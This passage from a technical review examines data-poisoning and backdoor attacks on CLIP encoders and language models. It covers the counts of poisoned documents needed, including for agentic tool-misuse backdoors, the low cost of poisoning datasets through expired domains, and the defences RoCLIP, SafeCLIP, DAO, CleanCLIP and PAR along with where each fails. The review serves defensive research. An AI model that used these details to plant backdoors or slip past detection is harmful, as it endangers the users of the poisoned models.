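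Fine-tuning results were similar. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, attack success changed little. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter model to misuse its software tools when a trigger appeared. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the study's 90% success threshold, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random seed, much as it did for the five-million-parameter CLIP encoders.

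The number of poisoned documents required also depends on what the model has to learn. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied a more complex behaviour, in which a trigger makes an agent take a harmful action, using a four-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens. With 50,000 poisoned documents, 0.01% of the corpus, the backdoor worked on about 1% of prompts after further training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, it worked on 20% to 24% of prompts. Each result comes from a single seed, but 50,000 documents is 200 times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish, so the "near-constant count" cannot be the same for all attacks.

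General damage to a model follows yet another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned data worsens a language model's predictions on ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the poison fraction:

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the fraction, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. A fixed number of bad documents would do less and less of this kind of damage as the corpus grew. A backdoor can behave differently because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean data gives the model little reason to unlearn the association.

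The same argument could apply to an unusual patch in a CLIP image. It is weaker for targeted poisoning, where the chosen photograph may resemble thousands of correctly captioned ones. CLIP's loss also compares each image-text pair with the others in its batch, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token in each document. The language-model results make it more plausible that a small number of poisoned pairs could backdoor CLIP, but they do not show how many it would take for OpenAI's encoder.

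### Whether outsiders could alter the data

All these experiments assume that the poisoned pairs reach the training set. Carlini and colleagues tested that assumption for public datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. They looked at expired domains, whose new owners can replace the images hosted there but not the captions, which are stored in the list.

In August 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of the dataset would have cost about $60 a year. To count downloads, they bought a few domains for each of ten datasets but served no images. Over six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

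About 40,000 images make up 0.01% of LAION-400M, which happens to be the number that the constant-fraction rule requires for a backdoor. So even under the less favourable rule, the cost of altering enough images would not have stopped an attacker. The fixed captions are a tighter limit, because only images whose captions already mention the attacker's class are useful. For the targeted attacks on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had to choose classes with at least 1,000 such captions on cheap domains.

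They also looked for signs that someone had already replaced images deliberately. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly since the dataset's release, which makes a deliberate replacement hard to spot. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. Six of the ten datasets later adopted the hash checks they recommended, which block replaced images if the people downloading the data apply them.

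Language-model datasets are exposed in other ways, because outsiders can add text to many web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that such an addition has a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to add text to about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. The number of poisoned documents in an experiment can therefore be hundreds of times smaller than the number of pages an attacker would have to change.

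The expired-domain results apply directly to the public datasets used for substitutes, but less so to OpenAI's. OpenAI never published a list of addresses, so an attacker would have had to place material on the right websites before the company's own crawl. The constant-fraction rule gives 40,000 poisoned pairs, twice OpenAI's cap of about 20,000 pairs per query, though captions that matched several queries could have entered under more than one of them. The constant-count rule gives 300 pairs, which would have fitted within the cap, but for a common query the sampling might have discarded most of them.

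## Finding poisoned data before or during pretraining

An attacker may need to alter only a tiny part of a web-scale dataset, so developers would like to remove poisoned pairs before training, or at least keep the encoder from learning them. The available methods give an image a different caption, hold some pairs back, or score every pair by how suspicious it looks, so only someone who has the training data can use them. Measuring how well a method works also requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, which in practice means planting them. Published tests therefore use substitute encoders, nearly always trained from scratch on CC3M or a sample of it.

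*When Modalities Fail to Tango* is an exception because it continues training existing encoders on poisoned CC3M data. Without poison, its main encoder reaches about 60% on ImageNet, far more than encoders trained on CC3M alone. But here too, the experimenters have the data and add the poison themselves.

### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which breaks up poisoned pairs by temporarily giving images other captions. RoCLIP keeps a pool of caption vectors about 2% the size of the dataset, adding the captions from each new batch and dropping the oldest. In every third pass over the data, it trains each image to match the closest caption in the pool instead of its own. Throughout training, it also randomly crops, flips, recolours or blurs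 the images and changes a few words in the captions.

Suppose an attacker has paired a photograph of a deer with captions about trucks. The encoder learns to place deer photographs near deer captions from thousands of ordinary examples, and it learns this faster than it learns the truck association from a few poisoned pairs. Early in training, the caption in the pool closest to the poisoned photograph is therefore unlikely to mention trucks. Two in every three passes still use the truck captions, but Yang and colleagues argue that the attack needs steadier repetition to succeed.

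Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP on a random sample of one million CC3M pairs because they lacked the computing power for more. They put 16 target images, each with 50 poisoned captions, into a single run, whereas Carlini and Terzis had trained 32 encoders per setting. RoCLIP reduced the number of successful attacks from 15 of 16 (93.75%) to two (12.5%). Even if the 16 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with RoCLIP would run from about 2% to 38%. A backdoor planted with 150 images worked on 78% of test images without the defence and on none with it.

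The caption pool and the random changes to images and captions each reduced the success of attacks on their own. In smaller runs on 100,000 pairs, the random changes alone cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5%, and that of a backdoor from 42.3% to 0.3%. The pool alone cut these rates to 0% and 0.7%. In the million-pair run, RoCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%, although simple classifiers trained on the image vectors improved.

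### SafeCLIP: starting with the pairs that agree

A year later, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, proposed SafeCLIP, which at first teaches the encoder to match images and captions only on the pairs that look most trustworthy. It works in four steps:

1. For five passes, the program trains the image network on images alone and the text network on captions alone. Similar images move together, and so do similar captions, but the networks learn nothing about which caption belongs to which image.
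2. It makes one pass with the ordinary CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. Large groups, such as dog photographs and captions about dogs, begin to line up. The image and caption of a poisoned pair belong to unrelated groups and stay far apart.
3. It computes the similarity of every pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. Pairs that very probably belong to the higher curve form the safe set.
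4. It trains with the CLIP loss on the safe set, and trains on the remaining images and captions separately. After each pass, it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

The probability that a pair with similarity s belongs to the higher curve is

p(s) = w₁N₁(s) / [w₁N₁(s) + w₂N₂(s)]

where N₁(s) and N₂(s) are the heights of the higher and lower curves at s, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of pairs under each. The threshold is 0.9. If the two curves hold equal shares, have a standard deviation of 0.05 and centre on 0.3 and 0.1, a pair with a similarity of 0.25 has p = 0.98 and enters the safe set. A pair with a similarity of 0.22 has p = 0.83 and stays out.

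Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP against targeted poisoning and four kinds of backdoor on four datasets, the largest being CC3M, and reported a single success rate for each of the 20 combinations. On CC3M, SafeCLIP reduced successful targeted poisonings from 15 in 16 to none, and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 100% to 0%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 19.4% to 18.2%.

Other groups found weaker protection. Zhang, Gao and colleagues re-tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on one million CC3M pairs in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025). Targeted poisoning succeeded 56.25% of the time against RoCLIP and 6.25% against SafeCLIP. Huang and colleagues tried one target image on their 2.3 million pairs, and the attack succeeded against both defences. A backdoor attack triggered by a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the image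 worked more than half the time against each defence.

The amount of poison may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the data, ten times the fraction in SafeCLIP's main test of targeted poisoning. Huang and colleagues attached about 230 poisoned captions to their single image, while RoCLIP's first test used 50 for each image.

### Whether SafeCLIP improves with scale

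Yang and colleagues also measured how much poison enters the first safe set at different dataset sizes, with 0.05% of the data poisoned each time. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, assuming the poison rate is a share of the safe set.

| Training pairs | Share in safe set | Poison rate in safe set | Poisoned pairs planted | Poisoned pairs in safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.25% | 0.00176% | 50 | 0.1 |
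| 1 million | 11.38% | 0.000375% | 500 | 0.4 |
| 3 million | 17.79% | 0.000606% | 1,500 | 3.2 |

The fractions of a pair are presumably averages over several attacks. Yang and colleagues emphasise the fall in the rate between 100,000 and one million pairs and conclude that SafeCLIP can protect training on large datasets. But the rate rose by about 60% between one and three million pairs, and the number of poisoned pairs rose with each increase in dataset size. With only three dataset sizes and so few poisoned pairs behind each figure, the results do not establish a trend in either direction.

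If the proportions at three million pairs also held for OpenAI's 400 million, an attacker who poisoned 0.05% of the data would plant 200,000 pairs, and about 430 would enter the first safe set. If the number of poisoned pairs decides the outcome, 430 might be enough for a backdoor, since 300 worked about half the time on CC3M. An attacker who planted only 300 pairs would probably get none or one into the safe set, because roughly one in 460 gets through. At that scale, SafeCLIP could therefore be quite effective against a small attack but fail against a large one.

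The warm-up may also behave differently on more data. Five passes over a million pairs involve ten times as many training steps as five passes over 100,000, so the lower poison rate could come from longer training and not from the data. The number of slow passes with the CLIP loss also matters. In one comparison, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set with no slow pass, 0.09% with one and 6.8% with two. The tests don't show how much slow training would suit 400 million pairs. When Yang and colleagues raised the poison fraction to 0.5%, the warm-up no longer separated most poisoned pairs from clean ones.

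### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues train an ordinary encoder on the suspect data, then use it to look for poisoned images. For each image q, they take a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure d(q), the distance from the image's vector to its 16th nearest neighbour in that batch. Images with a trigger tend to lie close to one another but far from everything else. If poison makes up 0.01% of the data, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so nearly all the neighbours of an image with a trigger are clean and its d(q) is large.

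Some clean images also lie in thinly populated regions, so the detector compares each image with its own neighbours:

score(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d(q)/d(o)

Here k is 16, and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. A score near 1 is normal. With two neighbours, an image at a distance of 0.6 whose neighbours have distances of 0.2 and 0.3 would score (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that reflects how many dimensions the data around that neighbour spread across. If that power were 2 for both neighbours in this example, the score would be (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. Developers can then discard the pairs with the highest scores and train a new encoder on the rest.

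Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on each of two image networks, with one poisoned encoder per combination. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean pair, so 50% is no better than guessing. With a ResNet-50, DAO's AUC was 97% for one attack and about 99% or more for the other nine. After they removed the top-scoring 10% of pairs and retrained, seven of nine attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The other two were a photo-filter trigger, which still worked on 9.6% of images, and a set of three triggers with different target classes, which worked on 15%. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

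Scoring CC3M takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but that excludes training the first encoder. The whole study took about 6,700 GPU-hours, including 3,712 for eight attacks on CC12M. For a dataset like OpenAI's, the method would require training on all the data once to find the poison, then training again to get a clean encoder. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean data for any other encoder, so the first training run could use a smaller network.

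### What could hide poison in a larger dataset

A larger dataset should not by itself make poisoned pairs less isolated, because 300 of them are far rarer among 400 million pairs than among three million, and the detector compares each image with a batch of the same small size. The detector also worked with more poison than the explanation about clean neighbours would lead us to expect. With 5% of the data poisoned, a batch holds about 100 poisoned pairs, yet the AUC was still above 99%. At 10% it fell to 65%, and increasing k to 256 restored it.

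The variety of the clean data is a bigger concern. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on CC12M and on RedCaps, the Reddit collection, with the same kind of network and the same poison fractions:

| Attack | CC3M | CC12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, captions changed | 99.9% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 97.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |

CC12M and RedCaps are about equally large, so size cannot explain why the ordinary patch is harder to find in RedCaps. Reddit may supply more unusual clean images that, like poisoned ones, have few close neighbours. OpenAI's cap on common queries could have had a similar effect by raising the share of unusual subjects.

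In the second attack, the experimenters put the patch only on images whose captions already named the attacker's class. These pairs look much more like ordinary ones, and more of them would probably pass a LAION-style similarity filter, so the poison left in a filtered dataset would be the kind that is harder to detect. To catch 95% of such pairs in CC3M, the detector also has to flag 11.5% of the clean pairs. At the same rate, it would flag 46 million clean pairs in a dataset of 400 million.

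Detection also depends on the choice of network. With a ViT-B/16, the AUC for the ten attacks ranged from 71% to 98%. Some of those attacks had barely worked, which could make them harder to detect, but the Hello Kitty trigger succeeded on 96% of images and its AUC was still only 84.5%.

### Newer detectors on the same small datasets

Zhang and colleagues developed OTCCLIP, a defence that also replaces captions but compares parts of an image with individual words, rather than using one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption. In tests on one million CC3M pairs, it stopped every targeted attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation could become a problem with very large datasets.

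CASCADE, the detector in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, treats the 100 pairs whose images and captions agree least as examples of poison, then looks for other pairs with similar captions. Its AUC averaged 98.7% across nine attacks on CC3M, compared with 92.9% for DAO. This comparison probably understates DAO's performance. The paper's DAO figures for four triggers are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published for a ViT-B/16, although the paper describes its encoder as a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues had reported AUCs of 99.7% to 99.9% for these triggers with a ResNet-50.

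CASCADE would also be harder to use at scale, because the 100 worst-matched pairs it uses might contain no poison. At its usual poison fraction of 0.5%, CC3M contains about 15,000 poisoned pairs, so all 100 can easily be poisoned. If an attacker had planted 300 pairs among 400 million, ordinary web captions unrelated to their pictures would vastly outnumber them.

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also uses CC3M. Its method compares a poisoned encoder's predictions with the objects that a separate segmentation model finds in each picture. It identified 87.4% of the 1,000 backdoored images in a sample and missed about 126.

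### A trigger that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on their downloaded copy of CC3M without adding any poison, and looked through the highest-scoring images. Apart from notices that a picture was unavailable, they found 798 similar images, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03% of the data, three times the fraction they had needed to make a patch backdoor work every time.

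To test whether encoders had learned this as a backdoor, they searched for a pattern that moves any image's vector towards the cake caption. The search adjusts the pattern and the area it covers, and favours small areas. On their own encoder, adding the resulting pattern to ImageNet test images produced the cake caption 92.4% of the time. When they repeated the search on OpenCLIP's released ResNet-50, the success rate was 98.9%.

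The dataset does contain the repeated images, but the evidence that the model learned a backdoor is weaker. As a control, Huang and colleagues searched twice for a pattern that would make images look like a great white shark, and reached only 45.4% and 13.1%. However, they started the cake search from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches from random noise, which gave the cake search an advantage. Starting from a shark picture would have been a fairer comparison. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on CC12M, whereas the count of 798 comes from CC3M.

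Both studies by Yang and colleagues treat every CC3M pair that the experimenters did not poison as clean. *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, published more than a year after the scan, still defines its starting dataset that way. The assumption has little effect on measurements of a planted attack, because an encoder trained on the same copy without the planted pairs would have learned the cake images too. It matters more when evaluating detectors, because each cake image or "unavailable" notice that a detector flags counts as a false alarm, even though a developer would want it removed. Such unwanted pairs may be why Huang and colleagues could discard a tenth of CC3M with almost no loss of accuracy.

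OpenAI's data may contain similar clusters. Outsiders could run the pattern search on the published weights, but if they found a strong pattern, they could not tell from it alone whether it came from a much-repeated picture, deliberate poisoning or the search itself.

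## Removing a backdoor from a trained encoder

People who download an encoder cannot filter its training data, and most cannot afford to train a replacement. If they suspect a backdoor, they can train the encoder further on a small set of clean image-text pairs and hope that the trigger stops working. Researchers test this method by planting a backdoor in a substitute encoder, which they either train from scratch or fine-tune from an existing model, and then trying to remove it. The same cleaning method can appear to reduce accuracy very little on one kind of substitute and substantially on the other.

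### How CleanCLIP works

*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) measured how a backdoor changes image vectors. It added a trigger to 500 ImageNet photographs and computed the squared distance between each photograph's vector and that of its triggered copy, which equals 2 minus twice their similarity. The average squared distance was 0.4 in a clean encoder, a similarity of 0.8, and 1.62 in a poisoned one, a similarity of 0.19. The poisoned encoder's vector for a triggered photograph therefore depended mostly on the trigger rather than on the rest of the picture.

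CleanCLIP fine-tunes the encoder with the usual CLIP loss plus a second loss that compares images only with images and captions only with captions. The program makes an altered copy of every image in the batch, for example by distorting it or changing its colours, and of every caption by changing a few words. If aᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and the altered copy of image j, the image part of the new loss is

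L(image→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The text part has the same form. With L as the CLIP loss, the total is

L_CleanCLIP = λ₁L + (λ₂/2) [ L(image→image) + L(text→text) ]

Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, are 1 by default. The new terms favour vectors that depend on features that the alterations preserve, such as the main object in a photograph. The clean pairs contain no triggers, so this training can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect.

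For their main test, Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders from scratch on CC3M. They poisoned 1,500 pairs, or 0.05% of the data, with "banana" as the attacker's target class. They then trained the encoders further, with ten passes over 100,000 clean CC3M pairs. The first four rows of the table give the attack success rate on ImageNet images, in per cent.

| Trigger | Before cleaning | CLIP loss only | New terms only | CleanCLIP |
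|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.5 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| Slight warping | 99.2 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 83.6 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| *Average zero-shot accuracy* | 18.9 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 18.5 |

CleanCLIP, which combines the CLIP loss with the new terms, removed most of the backdoor effect and kept most of the encoders' accuracy. Training with the CLIP loss alone preserved accuracy but left the backdoors in place. The encoders trained with only the new terms lost their backdoors, but also a third of their accuracy, because nothing kept images aligned with captions.

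The result depended on the amount and source of the clean data. With 10,000 or 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the noise patch still worked on half of all images. When Bansal and colleagues took the pairs from COCO or from SBU Captions, another public collection, average accuracy fell from 18.9% to about 15.1%. They also raised the learning rate and λ₂ for that test, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole drop.

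### Changing the pretraining loss

In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether CleanCLIP still removes backdoors when the pretraining loss changes. Several newer methods, such as SLIP, improve accuracy by adding a self-supervised loss, which needs no captions or labels, to pretraining. CleanCLIP's within-image and within-text terms are losses of this kind. Verma and colleagues trained one set of encoders with the CLIP loss alone and another with the CLIP loss plus these terms.

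The experiments used CC3M and CC6M, a six-million-pair subset of CC12M, and poisoned 0.05% of each with a noise patch. The backdoor worked on more than 99% of images in every encoder. Each encoder was then cleaned with 100,000 pairs at 12 or more learning rates and tested after every pass. The table gives the highest zero-shot accuracy among versions in which the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

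| Dataset | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | CLIP loss | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| CC3M | CLIP loss + self-supervised loss | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| CC6M | CLIP loss | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| CC6M | CLIP loss + self-supervised loss | 23.86% | 13.05% |

On CC6M, the first encoder lost no accuracy, while the second lost 45% of its accuracy. The two had the same or nearly the same datasets, image network, number of poisoned pairs and initial accuracy. Testing CleanCLIP only on the first encoder would have led to the wrong conclusion about the second.

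The runs differed in more than the pretraining loss. Those with only the CLIP loss used batches of 256, and those with both losses used batches of 128. Verma and colleagues kept the most accurate version of the first encoder, but for the second they chose the version closest to the first in accuracy. Matching the accuracies makes the comparison easier to read, but the two versions may come from different stages of training. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences from that of the loss.

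The drop in accuracy also depends on the cleaning effort. When Verma and colleagues cleaned the second CC6M encoder for up to 100 passes instead of 20, the loss of accuracy shrank from 45% to 24%. When they doubled the clean data, the loss rose to about 90%. More clean data is unlikely to make a backdoor harder to remove. The loss more likely rose because the search with doubled data tried no learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, where the main search had tried four. The 45% is therefore the best result of one search and may overstate how much accuracy must be lost to remove the backdoor.

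Cleaning might have failed because the second encoder had already trained with the losses used for cleaning. Verma and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding a third loss during cleaning, based on grouping similar images, but it did not help. They conclude that the stronger pretraining loss makes the backdoor harder to remove. However, their test kept the two losses that pretraining and cleaning shared, so it does not fully rule out the first explanation.

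Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, so a user without it could not use that rate to decide when to stop cleaning. For encoders pretrained with only the CLIP loss, the success rate fell smoothly during cleaning, and the user could stop at the end. For encoders pretrained with both losses, the best version came partway through, and further training could lower accuracy and strengthen the backdoor again. The figures after cleaning are therefore better than a user without the trigger could expect to achieve.

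When five of the 100,000 "clean" pairs were poisoned, encoders pretrained with the CLIP loss could keep their original accuracy only if the attack still succeeded 30% to 50% of the time. On the CC3M encoder pretrained with both losses, the attack's success rate never fell below 90%. A guaranteed clean set is a strong assumption, since even CC3M contains repeated images that may act as an unplanned trigger.

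The two studies also had different results on whether one of the backdoors forms at all. Bansal and colleagues pretrained an encoder on CC3M with both losses and put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas. The attack succeeded on 0.01% of images. Verma and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on CC6M, with 3,000 poisoned pairs instead of 1,500, and it succeeded on 88%.

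### Starting from OpenAI's weights

The encoders in these tests score at most 24% on ImageNet, far below the encoders people use in practice. Both groups therefore also planted the noise-patch backdoor in OpenAI's ResNet-50, which scores 59.6%.

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a trained encoder on 500,000 image-text pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The backdoor attack then worked on 94.6% of images, and the encoder's accuracy was 58.4%. Cleaning the encoder with 250,000 pairs reduced the attack's success rate to 17% and accuracy to 57.0%.

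Verma and colleagues used CC6M with the same 3,000 poisoned pairs as in their runs from scratch. The next table gives the relative change in accuracy after they cleaned each encoder to an attack success rate of 5% or less.

| Starting weights | Image network | Poisoned with the CLIP loss | Poisoned with both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ResNet-50 | +1% | −45% |
| Random | Vision transformer | −30% | −41% |
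| OpenAI's | ResNet-50 | −17% | −33% |

Cleaning lowers accuracy more with the added loss in every row, which supports the study's main finding. But the gap between the columns is 46 points in the first row, 11 in the second and 16 in the third. The claim that CleanCLIP doesn't reduce accuracy with the ordinary CLIP loss holds only in the first row. This matters because OpenAI's widely used ViT-L/14 is a vision transformer.

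For OpenAI's ResNet-50, a 17% relative loss in accuracy means a fall from about 60% to about 50%. Bansal and colleagues lost only 1.4 points on the same network, but they accepted an attack success rate of 17%. Under the stricter 5% limit, three of their four CC3M results would also count as failures.

The encoders in the first and third rows of the table have the same dataset, image network and number of poisoned pairs, but they differ in three other ways. One started from random weights, had an accuracy of about 24% before cleaning, and learned the backdoor at a learning rate of 0.001. The other started from OpenAI's weights, had an accuracy of about 60% before cleaning, and learned the backdoor at a rate of 0.0000005. A poor search for cleaning settings probably doesn't explain the difference in cleaning results, since Verma and colleagues tried 69 learning rates on the OpenAI encoder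 and only 12 on the other.

Much of the 17% loss in accuracy probably has little to do with the backdoor. An encoder trained only on Conceptual Captions should lose little accuracy when fine-tuned on more pairs of the same kind. OpenAI's encoder was trained on 400 million pairs of a different kind, and fine-tuning on a small caption collection can overwrite some of what it learned. The CC3M encoders that Bansal and colleagues cleaned with captions unlike their training data lost a similar share of their accuracy.

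*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from backdoored copies of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Fine-tuning one copy on 100,000 clean pairs with the CLIP loss alone lowered its accuracy from 61.7% to 51.4%. CleanCLIP also left it at 51.4%, so its extra loss terms did not lower accuracy further. Cleaning a weak substitute trained from scratch therefore hides a loss of accuracy that would matter for the original encoder.

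### Perturb and Recover

CleanCLIP's image alterations may help against some triggers more than others. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspected that CleanCLIP removes noise triggers well because its alterations distort images in much the same way as those triggers. They designed triggers with a regular structure, such as stripes or a printed word, and proposed PAR, a cleaning method that doesn't depend on strong alterations.

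PAR pushes the encoder away from its poisoned state while the CLIP loss keeps images and captions matched. For each batch of clean pairs, it compares every new image vector with the vector the poisoned encoder gives the same image:

S_image = average of ‖new vector − old vector‖² = 2 − 2 × (average similarity of new and old)

S_text is the same quantity for captions. With a threshold h, the loss is

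L_PAR = L − ½ [ S_image (if S_image ≤ h) + S_text (if S_text ≤ h) ]

Because of the minus sign, moving the new vectors away from the old ones lowers the loss until the distance exceeds h. After that, only the CLIP loss L remains. Singh and colleagues set h to 2.15, which corresponds to an average similarity of −0.075, so on average the new vectors end up slightly more than 90 degrees from the old ones.

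This loss doesn't guarantee that training removes the backdoor. Reversing the sign of every image and text vector would raise both distances to 4, their maximum, but would leave every image-text similarity unchanged, including those the backdoor relies on. Only experiments can show whether training finds a more useful solution.

To save computation, Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's released weights rather than training from scratch. They made five passes over 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, and cleaned the resulting models with 250,000 other CC3M pairs. They chose h so that both methods would leave the ResNet-50 with about 53% accuracy on ImageNet, down from 57% or 58%. Before cleaning, the attacks in the next table succeeded on 86% to 100% of images, except for noise over the whole image on ViT-B/32, which succeeded on 51%. The table gives the success rates after cleaning,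 in per cent.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Noise over the whole image | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Striped patch | 62.3 | 42.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 61.8 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Faint triangles over the whole image | 48.7 | 10.3 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
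| The word "Watermarked" | 42.4 | 18.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |

PAR did at least as well as CleanCLIP in every case, but neither removed the striped patch. CleanCLIP worked much better against faint stripes with a ViT-B/32 image network than with a ResNet-50, but much worse against triangles. A ranking of triggers from one encoder may therefore not hold for another, even when both come from OpenAI and have similar accuracy.

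One experiment supports the explanation for CleanCLIP's failures. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's image alterations, the success rate of the faint-stripe trigger on ResNet-50 fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but that of the printed-word trigger fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. PAR also depends somewhat on its image alterations, which include adding random noise and blanking out small patches. Without the noise, the faint stripes still worked on 18.7% of images after cleaning.

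The size of PAR's advantage depends on the training settings. On the striped patch, raising CleanCLIP's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00003 cut the attack's success rate from 62.3% to 16.8% and lowered accuracy by about three points. When PAR used CleanCLIP's learning-rate schedule instead of its own default, the attack's success rate was 51.5%, which halves PAR's lead. Repeated cleaning runs with PAR varied by about six points on this trigger, so the remaining difference is not very reliable. For faint stripes over the whole image, the attack's success rate was 25.4% for PAR with CleanCLIP's schedule and 61.8% for CleanCLIP, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

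Singh and colleagues also test cleaning on a SigLIP encoder. With the printed word as the trigger, the attack's success rate was 87.6% after CleanCLIP and 30.9% after PAR. Training this encoder from scratch for such a test would require a public replacement for Google's private WebLI data, so fine-tuning is more practical. On OpenAI's ViT-L/14, PAR cut the striped patch's success rate to zero, compared with 84.5% after CleanCLIP, but the encoder cleaned with PAR was also about three percentage points less accurate.

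Cleaning an encoder can lower its accuracy even if it has no backdoor, which matters to people who don't know whether theirs has one. PAR lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's unpoisoned ResNet-50 from 59.6% to 54.3%, about as much as it did for the poisoned encoders. This loss was measured on an original encoder, so it doesn't depend on how closely a planted backdoor resembles one from the withheld data.

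### Backdoors learned early and late

The main cleaning tests differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Starting weights | Poisoned pairs | Poison fraction | Passes over the poisoned data | Accuracy before cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Random | 1,500 in 3 million | 0.05% | 64 | 19% |
| Bansal and colleagues | OpenAI's | 1,500 in 500,000 | 0.3% | 5 | 58% |
| Verma and colleagues | Random | 3,000 in 6 million | 0.05% | 64 | 24% |
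| Verma and colleagues | OpenAI's | 3,000 in 6 million | 0.05% | 64 | 60% |
| Singh and colleagues | OpenAI's | 2,000 in 400,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 57–58% |

The fine-tuned encoders have realistic accuracy, but they learn the backdoor only at the end of training, over 2.5 million samples in the test by Bansal and colleagues. Encoders trained from scratch see poisoned pairs throughout training, but their accuracy is so low that cleaning may affect it quite differently than it would in a more accurate encoder.

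The fraction of poisoned pairs explains part of the difference between backdoors trained from scratch and those added by fine-tuning. In other runs from scratch, Bansal and colleagues kept 1,500 poisoned pairs and shrank the dataset. After cleaning, the attack succeeded 7.7% of the time with three million pairs, 10.9% with 1.5 million and 24.7% with 500,000. The smallest dataset had the same number and fraction of poisoned pairs as their test on OpenAI's weights, where the attack succeeded 17% of the time after cleaning. So at the same fraction, the fine-tuned backdoor no longer looks harder to remove.

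That comparison is still rough, because Bansal and colleagues cleaned the OpenAI encoder with 250,000 pairs and the others with 100,000, at different learning rates. They also seem to have used a larger λ₂ for the three-million-pair result than for the smallest dataset, which had 500,000 pairs. With the larger value, the rate for the smallest dataset fell from 24.7% to 14%, still nearly twice the rate for three million pairs.

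Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with fine-tuned encoders. Halving the poison fraction from 0.5% to 0.25% lowered the striped patch's success rate after CleanCLIP from 62% to about 40%, and after PAR from 42% to about 19%. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned pairs also halved. Tests that poison 0.3% or 0.5% of the data may therefore make cleaning look harder than it would be for an encoder with a much smaller poison fraction.

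Backdoors planted during fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those planted during pretraining. On the CC3M encoders of Bansal and colleagues, fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone left all three triggers with altered captions working on at least 98% of images. In a 2025 study by Abdelraheem and colleagues, the same kind of fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors that earlier fine-tuning had planted in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The attack success rate fell from 84.5% to 13.7% for the noise patch, from 99.7% to 2.0% for noise over the whole image, and from 93.1% to under 0.1% for warping.

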